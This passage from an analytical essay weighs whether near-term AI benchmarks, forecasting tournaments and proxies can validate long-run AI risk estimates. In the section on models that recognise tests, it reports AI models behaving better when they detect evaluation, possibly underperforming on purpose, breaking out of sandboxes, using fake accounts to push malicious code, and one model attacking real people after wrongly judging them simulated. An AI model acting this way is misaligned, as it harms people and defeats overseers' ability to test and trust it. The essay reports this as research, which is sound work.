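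The superforecasters were closer on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and they were less wrong about AI, where change came quickly. Whether the XPT gives us reason to trust the experts more on AI therefore depends on whether we count their mistakes on other subjects, such as hydrogen. The two groups are about equal across all the questions, and the AI questions alone provide very few independent results.

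The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of several long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What the study could have missed

The sample was too small to rule out a modest link between near-term accuracy and long-run forecasts. If all 169 participants were included, a correlation would have to reach about 0.15 to pass the usual significance test, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.21 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. For the same chance of detection, the true correlation would have to be 0.31 in a group of 80 people and 0.49 among the 30 or so AI experts.

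Accuracy scores also depend heavily on luck, especially since each participant answered only some of the short-run questions. Luck weakens the observed correlation between accuracy and beliefs. If it accounts for two thirds of the variance in scores, a true correlation of 0.37 between skill and beliefs would appear as only 0.21.

A correlation as small as 0.21 can still reflect large differences in forecasts, because estimates of extinction risk vary enormously. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the middle half of the XPT's AI experts gave estimates from 0.25% to 12%. If estimates across the whole tournament vary this much and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then with a correlation of 0.21 the typical estimates of the most and least accurate quarters of participants would differ by a factor of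 nearly five. For comparison, the experts' and superforecasters' medians differ by a factor of eight. So short-run accuracy isn't a strong guide to anyone's long-run views, but the study can't exclude a link large enough to matter to the dispute.

### Whether skill lasts

According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, most forecasts in the project that identified the superforecasters looked only one to six months ahead. The grant-making organisation searched for older exercises that looked ten years ahead or more, and concluded that it could learn little from them. Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, somebody predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and there was usually no simple prediction rule to compare their forecasts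 with.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked 47 people for the probability that each of about 20 countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022 all these questions had resolved.

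The same researchers' *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. A score of 1 means every event that happened received a higher probability than every event that didn't, and guessing would score 0.5.

| | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, other forecasters | 0.93 | 0.89 |
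| Border changes, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists' forecasts of which countries would get nuclear weapons were almost as good at 25 years as at five. Specialists had no advantage in forecasting borders, and everyone's accuracy fell faster there. Error, measured by the Brier score, grew by 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders. Part of that growth occurs because more countries change over 25 years than over five, and events closer to a 50% chance are harder to score well on.

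The political scientist Daniel Treisman attributes the difference between the two subjects to how regular their causes are. A country needs known materials, money and motives to build a nuclear bomb, so specialists know what to look for, whereas borders change for many local reasons. If Treisman is right, how far ahead a forecast looks matters less than whether the forecaster understands the process. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so nobody knows whether its causes would be as regular as those of nuclear proliferation or as varied as those of border changes.

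The nuclear result is also fragile. Only 15 of the 47 forecasters counted as specialists on nuclear weapons, and only three countries on the list, India, Pakistan and North Korea, acquired them openly. When Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for alternative histories, the specialists' lead grew if Iran had built a bomb before 2022 and disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. To give forecasters a fair chance, they had also picked events that happen in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years, which excludes extinction.

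Another problem is that people may ask long-range questions only when the answers look predictable, which would hide any loss of accuracy at longer horizons. Rethink Priorities avoided this in its analysis of development trials by comparing predictions of the same result from different distances. For example, it predicted a deworming programme's effect after ten years once from two years of data and once from six. Error grew slowly and roughly linearly over horizons of up to 20 years. But these predictions came from the surrogate index, not from people's judgement.

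Long-run forecasting also requires adding up risk over many years, which short-run questions don't test. A 1% annual chance of nuclear war compounds to 63% over a century, if each year is independent. Someone who is accurate about next year may still give a figure close to 1% for the whole century.

### Agreeing about the next year

Near-term accuracy can't show which of two people's long-run forecasts to trust if they give the same near-term forecasts. An optimist who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% and a pessimist who puts it at 20% will get the same score on benchmark questions if they give the same probabilities to every result.

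Forecasters can easily agree about near-term benchmarks and disagree about long-run risk, because the risk depends on several steps and benchmarks bear on only some of them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned participants both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Suppose one participant thinks such AI would have a 20% chance of destroying humanity, and another thinks 0.2%. Their overall estimates would be 18% and 0.18%, even if they agreed about every mathematics test between now and 2030.

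A survey by the website AI Digest, analyzed by the research group Epoch AI, shows that a year of forecasts can do little to separate forecasters. In the survey, 421 people forecast how far AI would advance by the end of 2025. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

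| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
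| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% |

The starting figures for the first two benchmarks jumped to 24% and 71.7% when OpenAI announced a new model, o3. Some forecasters also gave ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it on the benchmarks, but only 58% did on revenue.

On the benchmarks related to AI research, people who expected machines to match humans by 2030 averaged a score of −0.014, and those who expected it later averaged 0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so this gap is tiny (p = 0.39). But 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the comparison can't show how well a real sceptic would have done. It also sorts people by when they expect powerful AI, not by how dangerous they think it is.

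Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who expects general AI to take several decades. A key disagreement between them is how much benchmark progress means. Erdil can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still have long timelines, because he thinks the scores are a poor measure of how far away general AI is.

The direction of people's errors also varies between question sets. In an earlier Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated growth in computing and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. In the AI Digest survey, respondents came close on several benchmarks but predicted barely half the actual revenue. Accuracy on one year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on economic questions, even for the following year.

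### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI systems might automate programming and then, over the course of 2027, advance to superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped write the scenario, compared it with what had happened. For each measurable prediction they calculated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

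OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the scenario, scores on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but actual scores reached only 74.5%. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, such as that AI agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice.

Lifland and Kokotajlo got the 65% by averaging over categories. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, because seven of the predictions were about computing power. The length of programming tasks that AI can complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace in one version of their forecast and 0.66 times the pace in another, which they had published with an error.

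*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (August 2026) put the pace of real progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's, and the team used 75% to extrapolate. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 computing predictions, so progress may not have sped up as much as the higher estimate suggests. Their least accurate prediction was how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario had also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026, but the team found little sign of this.

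This is fairly impressive evidence about the speed of progress, and people who thought in 2025 that the scenario was fantasy should take it more seriously. But Lifland and Kokotajlo graded only their own predictions, so we can't tell from the figure whether someone who expected slower progress would have been more accurate.

The pace also makes almost no difference to the risk of extinction by 2100. At 75% of the scenario's pace, a leading company would start to prefer losing its human programmers to losing its AI in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the scenario. Even a ten-year delay would leave most of the century. Whether people can control such systems matters much more, and no prediction about revenue or benchmarks tests that.

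Near-term scoring can even penalise people who are right about the direction of events. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, grades its own one-year forecasts and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. It attributes the misses mostly to timing. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked this wrong a year later, but somebody has since spent that much.

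### A hundred unlikely events

We would need many of a forecaster's small probabilities to find out whether they are accurate. Take 100 independent events. If each has a 3% chance, the probability that none happens is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. If each has a 0.4% chance, it is 67%. So if none happened, the evidence would favour, by 14 to 1, a forecaster who had said 0.4% every time over one who had said 3%.

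That would be good evidence about how the two people handle unlikely events in general. It applies to AI extinction only if an error there would come from the same habit. Suppose we start by giving equal weight to 3% and 0.4% for extinction, for an average of 1.7%. If the person who said 3% judges AI the same way she judges other unlikely events, the hundred quiet outcomes should lower our estimate to about 0.6%. But if there is only a 20% chance of that, and her view otherwise comes from arguments specific to AI, our estimate should fall only to about 1.5%. The hundred events provide no information about whether 20% is right.

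According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people in the XPT who gave high estimates for one kind of catastrophe tended to give high estimates for others. This is some evidence that a common habit affects their forecasts of different risks. It might reflect general gloominess or a correct belief that civilisation is fragile.

The events also have to be independent. A hundred questions about AI in the next five years could all depend on whether AI agents become reliable enough to run things unsupervised. In the extreme case where either all hundred events happen or none do, seeing none has a 97% chance under one forecast and 99.6% under the other, so it gives almost no evidence about which forecast is better. Events that are closer to independent, such as coups and earthquakes in countries far apart, mostly have historical records. A forecaster can do well on those by looking up how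 often they happen, which she can't do for human extinction from AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that you can't use a track record to identify a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, you would need about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure of ranking the two correctly.

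Those numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions and that both forecast 99% of them perfectly. If they answered the same questions, their luck would cancel out, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If organisers also asked only about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would do. That is still far more independent, unlikely, quickly resolving questions than anyone has asked a single group of people. The winner would also have shown skill only on the kinds of events asked about.

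Tournament questions also tend to be about whether something will happen, not how bad it would be. Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his colleagues called superforecasting research a "masquerade" and objected to assessing extreme outcomes with tournaments instead of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with them. Tetlock and his co-authors answered their paper in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), arguing that training good forecasters and warning people about systemic risk are compatible aims.

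Taleb's objection applies to AI accidents. Suppose two forecasters both give a 10% chance that an AI accident will kill at least 100 people by 2030. One believes that the death tolls of such accidents follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, and the other believes the exponent is 1. Their 2030 forecasts will get the same score, but by the arithmetic in the previous section, they differ a thousandfold on how often such an accident would kill at least 100 million people.

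### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on probabilities of AI extinction. A probability can rest on past cases, as a car insurer's does, or on a reliable theory. Estimates for asteroids use both, since astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can calculate the effects of a large one. Estimates for AI extinction have neither, so they are guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor found only ordinary speculation in the reasons that XPT participants gave. A forecaster's good record on other questions isn't enough to justify trusting her on this one, just as we wouldn't believe an excellent election forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a number without a method behind it doesn't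 provide one.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it and then hear the same view from their colleagues. This is plausible, but the nuclear forecasts are a small piece of evidence against it. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that specialists would exaggerate the danger they study, but found that everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and specialists did so less than others.

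Narayanan and Kapoor's other, weaker reason is that the logarithmic score has no limit on its penalty for giving too low a probability to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But someone who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 0.505%, which is her actual probability for the event.

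Hickman (2024) defends numerical risk estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman, who works for Metaculus and used to work for the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that calling a risk "negligible", as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is also a forecast, only a vaguer one. A reader commenting on their essay makes a related objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor have no grounds for claiming that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

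Hickman also argues that changes in a forecast are informative even when the event has few precedents. Metaculus users gave a 34% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting in general more than forecasts of extinction, because Metaculus users had seen hundreds of other political questions resolve.

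In another of her examples, an optimist puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happens, the optimist raises the extinction risk to one in a thousand. This breaks the averaging rule, because an event with a 1% chance can multiply a probability by at most 100, which gives one in ten thousand. Readers can catch the mistake only because the optimist gave numbers instead of just expressing mild concern. But she works on forecasting for a living and still made the mistake in an example she could choose freely.

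The two sides disagree less about track records than they seem to. Hickman says that people who keep being surprised by the pace of AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss it as hype. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people who have forecast AI milestones well are more likely to do so again, although they think most milestones are poorly defined or unimportant. They also say that anyone who insists on using the XPT's extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because trained forecasters have beaten domain experts in past research. The XPT's later results weaken that advice, since superforecasters and experts were equally accurate overall and the experts were less surprised by AI progress.

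A government doesn't always have to decide whom to trust. In the earlier example, a safeguard is worth buying if its cost is below the percentage probability of extinction. The choice between the superforecasters and the experts therefore matters only for costs between their medians, 0.38 and 3. At either median, a safeguard that costs 0.2 is worth buying and one that costs 5 isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that even the superforecasters' estimate may be far too high, prefer policies that would still do some good if the risk were close to zero.

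## Proxies that change when people act on them

A company or government that takes a proxy seriously will act on it, and this can break the proxy's link to the risk. People may change the proxy's answer directly without changing what it stood for. The test or rule that produces the answer may change, so that the same answer means something else. Or an alarming answer may lead people to prevent the outcome it pointed to.

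### Developers train towards the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 problems from an older set. Each problem is a real request for a fix in one of 12 open-source projects. An AI model writes the fix, which passes if it satisfies tests the model can't see. The benchmark was a proxy for risk from the start, because OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) tied the ability to do such work unaided to the "Medium" level of autonomy in the company's preparedness framework, its scheme for tracking dangerous abilities.

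Developers soon had commercial reasons to care about the score. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often put the score first when announcing a new Claude model, and that some people's job was to raise it. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey forecast high scores for this reason, so they were partly forecasting how hard companies would try.

The best score on SWE-bench Verified then rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated why. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of its models couldn't solve reliably, and that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that the problem didn't ask for. This means about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems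 were faulty, so an excellent programmer who worked only from the problem statements might score about 84%.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 faulty problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, though a few may have been lucky guesses. In one of them, the hidden tests required an unmentioned setting, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some problems, so they must have seen those problems in training. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

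Much of this exposure was probably accidental, since developers train on public code anyway, but it affects the proxy just as deliberate exposure would. The medical equivalent is a drug that raises a pregnant woman's CD4 count without acting on the virus.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so at least about ten of the 80 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks accept incomplete fixes, which inflates scores, while others reject correct ones. AI models also became much better at programming over this period, which makes the false part of the gain harder to see.

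### Questions that lose their source

The AI Digest survey also asked whether four risk ratings in OpenAI's framework would rise during 2025. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that the persuasion rating would go from medium to high. In April OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, and the question resolved as neither yes nor no. The other three ratings all rose.

A voided question wastes forecasts, and it can also bias the record if companies tend to drop a category when its rating is about to rise. Suppose a survey asks 100 such questions, half of which would resolve yes if no category were dropped. If companies drop the category in 20 of the yes cases and five of the no cases, 30 yeses and 45 noes remain, so the share of yeses falls from 50% to 40%. OpenAI may have had unrelated reasons for dropping persuasion. There is also some evidence against the suspicion that companies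 hide bad news. Epoch AI found that some respondents had expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on the hacking test Cybench, but the reported score was still well above the median forecast.

Companies also revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps people develop new biological or chemical weapons. A question about whether Anthropic will announce by 2028 that a model has crossed its AI research threshold would refer to a different event after August than before, even with the same wording.

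### Models that recognise tests

A test can also stop working as it did even if nobody changes it. AI models increasingly notice when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, warns that such models may deliberately underperform on ability tests, or behave better than they otherwise would. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. Similarly, lymph node scans became misleading once PI3K inhibitors drove cancer cells into the blood.

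*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model, which Anthropic released in November 2026, breaks out of sealed test environments less than its predecessors did. It was also more aware of being tested. Using readings from inside the model, Anthropic found that it treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of behaviour tests, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, nobody can tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

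The same doubt applies to other models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. The two organizations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they detected that they were being tested.

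A small experiment suggests that the distortion can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two models in an environment that tempts them to cheat by taking a shortcut. In some runs, the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

| Runs in which the model took the shortcut | Without the line | With the line |
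|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the newer model cheats 87% less often than the older one, compared with 40% less often without it. The experiment took a couple of days and covered only one environment, so the exact figures shouldn't carry much weight.

Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results a lot if the description was correct and worsened them a lot if it was wrong. The line in peralice's experiment may have had an effect because it hinted at a purpose.

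A model can also mistake real life for a test. During a security incident at the UK institute in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the situation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model has recognised the test.

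### When the warning works

Anthropic at first kept its Claude Mythos model from the public because of the harm it could do to other people's software. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, expected chaos if anyone with a credit card could use it, since it could find unknown flaws in every major operating system. Schenck (2026) reports in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out* that in June 2026 the company released Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and reserved the more permissive Mythos 5 for security researchers. Fable's filters still block the riskiest requests, although Pogorelec reports that version 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early testing.

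If the predicted attacks never happen, the original finding may have exaggerated the danger, or the safeguards may have worked. The record of attacks alone isn't enough to tell which.

Suppose companies test 100 models for dangerous hacking ability, and 20 fail. If nobody reacted, eight of the 20 that failed and four of the 80 that passed would each lead to a serious attack. Now suppose companies add safeguards to every model that fails. The table shows what a researcher would later find in the records, depending on how many of the eight attacks the safeguards prevent. The last column is the likelihood ratio of a failed test.

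| Attacks prevented | Attacks after a failed test (20 models) | Attacks after a pass (80 models) | Apparent likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 (40%) | 4 (5%) | 4.9 |
| Six | 2 (10%) | 4 (5%) | 1.7 |
| Seven | 1 (5%) | 4 (5%) | 1.0 |
| All eight | 0 | 4 (5%) | 0 |

The test is equally good in every row, and companies knew which models to safeguard because of it. But if the safeguards prevent six attacks, a critic can truthfully say that no attack followed 18 of the 20 warnings. If they prevent seven, the test seems uninformative, and if they prevent all eight, failing it looks like a sign of safety. The same illusion appears in breast cancer trials when women whose tumours didn't disappear receive effective extra chemotherapy.

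### What forecasters and regulators need

A forecaster predicting how many attacks to expect can use the 10% in the second row. That figure already includes the companies' reaction, and it will remain accurate as long as they keep reacting the same way. She needs to know that the association between failed tests and attacks is stable, but not why it exists.

The same figure is dangerous for a regulator. If the regulator concludes that models that fail the test are hardly worse than models that pass, and lets companies drop the safeguards, the rate of attacks after a failed test returns to 40%.

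The regulator might instead use the test as a target and demand that no more than five models in 100 fail. Suppose companies still safeguard every model that fails and prevent three quarters of the attacks. They could meet the target by removing the hacking ability from 15 of the 20 failing models, making them as safe as any other model that passes. Or they could train the models in a way that happens to make those 15 better at recognising the test.

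| | Models that fail | Attacks after a failed test | Attacks after a pass | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the target | 20 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 15 models lose the ability | 5 | 0.5 | 4.75 | 5.25 |
| 15 models recognise the test | 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |

The proxy improves by the same amount in the last two rows, but in the last row the number of attacks nearly doubles because 15 dangerous models no longer get safeguards. To set a target sensibly, the regulator needs evidence about which of these outcomes usually follows when companies lower the failure rate. That evidence would be a trial-level association, with company training methods in place of drugs. The forecaster is also worse off, because a pass used to mean a 5% chance of an attack and means 10.5% after the models learn to recognise the test.

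### Remedies

Question writers can ask for separate forecasts under different responses. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official learns little from a 20% forecast of some event about whether a given action would change that chance, and they recommend asking how forecasts differ under different policies. In the hacking example, forecasters would estimate the chance of an attack after a failed test with safeguards (10%) and without them (40%). Separate forecasts would also help explain why the worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies disagreed about whether a warning shot raises the risk, since some may have assumed a strong reaction and others none.

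This remedy has two drawbacks. Only the branch that happens can be scored, so if companies always add safeguards, nobody will ever score the 40% forecast. Companies may also add safeguards mainly to the most dangerous models, which distorts the comparison. Suppose that ten of the 20 failing models would each have a 60% chance of leading to an attack and the other ten a 20% chance. If companies safeguard only the first ten and halve their risk, attacks would follow about 30% of the safeguarded models and 20% of the rest, so safeguards would look harmful. A question writer can avoid this second problem by asking what would happen if a law required safeguards on every model that failed.

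The usual advice for dealing with optimised benchmarks is to keep the questions secret and replace them often. OpenAI wants more benchmarks that experts write privately, and suggests putting public ones behind passwords and filtering them out of training data. Sarma and colleagues describe tests with new questions every month, or questions that a program generates as the test runs. Secrecy helps when models remember answers, but much less when they recognise that they are being tested, since an unfamiliar test may still look like a test. For that problem, it seems better to measure the gap between tests and real use, as Hsu and Arnesen are starting to do.

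Replacing a test also interrupts the series of scores. A question about a model's score in 2030 is useless if the benchmark is gone by 2027, unless somebody runs the old and new versions on the same models for a while and works out how the scores correspond. Running both versions is expensive. Bova (2025), in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*, simulated tracking AI abilities on a limited budget and found that testers who carry on as usual may not detect new abilities until long after they appear.

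Independent resolvers partly solve the problem of companies judging themselves. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Anthropic gathers plenty of data on each new model and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. He thinks most of these decisions are good, and he agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its next biological threshold. But he objected to the company's decision on the threshold for AI research, because METR had estimated days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. A question that relied on Anthropic's announcement would have resolved no, while one that asked whether METR's central estimate would exceed 1.5 would have resolved yes.

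If three resolvers are each wrong 20% of the time, independently, their majority vote is wrong about 10% of the time. The gain shrinks if they share sources, and outsiders who study a company mostly see what it chooses to show them. Careful judges also disagree. When OpenAI had two groups check the same flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, researchers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks and human engineers counted 249.

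The easiest remedy is to specify the source in advance, including its version and a substitute. The persuasion question could have used the framework as it stood when the survey opened, and named an outside panel to apply it if OpenAI stopped doing so. However, this also preserves any faults in the source. If a 2024 question had been tied firmly to SWE-bench Verified, forecasters could still be predicting results on a test whose publisher no longer reports the scores.

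## The main kinds of AI question, judged one by one

Forecasters and researchers have written hundreds of near-term questions about AI, and nearly all fall into seven kinds. Four tests help show what each kind is useful for.

1. Would people with rival views of AI risk predict different answers? If they expect the same answer, learning it probably won't bring them closer.
2. Does any evidence link the answer to a catastrophe, or at least to a step on the way? A plausible story is the weakest support that medical reviewers recognise.
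3. Can the answer change while the risk stays the same?
4. Will the question resolve by about 2030 without a dispute over its wording?

How much each test matters depends on whether the question is meant to change a forecast, grade forecasters or judge a policy.

### Benchmarks and contests

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions about AI every month. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) includes answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

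The test had only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out, so what looks like four years of progress in a few weeks came from GPT-5.2 solving five. Other leading models had already solved three between them.

Questions of this kind show whether someone expects fast or slow AI progress, but only weakly indicate whether they fear catastrophe. LEAP's experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers about progress. They differ more on METR's time-horizon measure, which rates AI models by how long the software tasks they can complete would take a human. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected a model to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. On this measure, the superforecasters, who are usually the less worried group, expected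 faster progress.

Leading benchmarks also often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, so a question about a score in 2030 may need a test that doesn't exist yet. They suggest that planners use a more durable milestone and revise any assumption that powerful AI is far off once AI systems can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks.

Sempere's *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list commissioned by Open Philanthropy, rates AI questions by importance. Sempere gave one star out of three to the question of when an AI would reach silver-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, and three stars to whether the first model trained with ten times GPT-4's computing power would send out unauthorised copies of itself. The list marks the second question as possibly unresolvable.

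### What the Olympiad medal was worth

In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the Olympiad, a gold-medal score. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) counts this as a settled forecast. Participants in the XPT had thought this very unlikely so soon, but they don't necessarily need to change their minds a great deal, because a surprising event isn't always informative.

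Suppose a forecaster in 2022 gave a 30% chance that AI able to do nearly all human mental work would arrive by 2040. To interpret the medal, she also needs to estimate how likely a gold by mid-2025 was in each case, say 5% if such AI was going to arrive by 2040 and 1.2% if it wasn't. Her overall probability of a gold was then 0.30 × 5% + 0.70 × 1.2% = 2.3%, the same as the XPT superforecasters' average, and the likelihood ratio is about 4. If she had estimated 2.3% in both cases, the medal would have surprised her just as much, but she would have learned nothing from it about whether such AI would arrive by 2040.

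To estimate the risk from the timeline, she also has to assume how much more dangerous early arrival is. In the spring of 2026 the median LEAP expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress was rapid up to 2030, and 2% if it was slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The table uses that factor of five, which is probably too large, since arrival in 2039 would leave more time to prepare than arrival in 2030. It also assumes that the medal affects the risk only through the timeline, and that everyone starts from the same 30%.

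| Assumed likelihood ratio | Powerful AI by 2040 | Extinction risk, starting at 3% | Extinction risk, starting at 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.0% | 0.38% |
| 1.5 | 39% | 3.5% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 46% | 3.9% | 0.49% |
| 4 | 63% | 4.8% | 0.61% |

Even a ratio of 4, which doubles the chance of early arrival, raises the risk by only 60%. The XPT's experts and superforecasters started at 3% and 0.38%, so their estimates would still differ by a factor of about eight.

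A ratio between 1.5 and 2 seems more reasonable than 4. Olympiad problems have answers that a computer or a marker can check, which suits the way developers train models, so an AI could win gold while remaining poor at messier work. The AI Forecast Ledger has settled five predictions about AI, and only the Olympiad medal came true. The failed ones include AI agents joining the workforce in 2025 and AI being smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site collects the most prominent predictions, so this isn't a fair sample, but it fits the idea that AI advanced faster in contests than in general usefulness.

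### Compute, spending and revenue

The questions that McCaslin and colleagues wrote from their interviews include one that requires somebody to train a model with at least 6.4 × 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2030, and another that requires revenue from deep learning to at least double over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030. In Sempere's list, the size of the largest training run has the top rating and is marked as suitable for a forecasting tournament.

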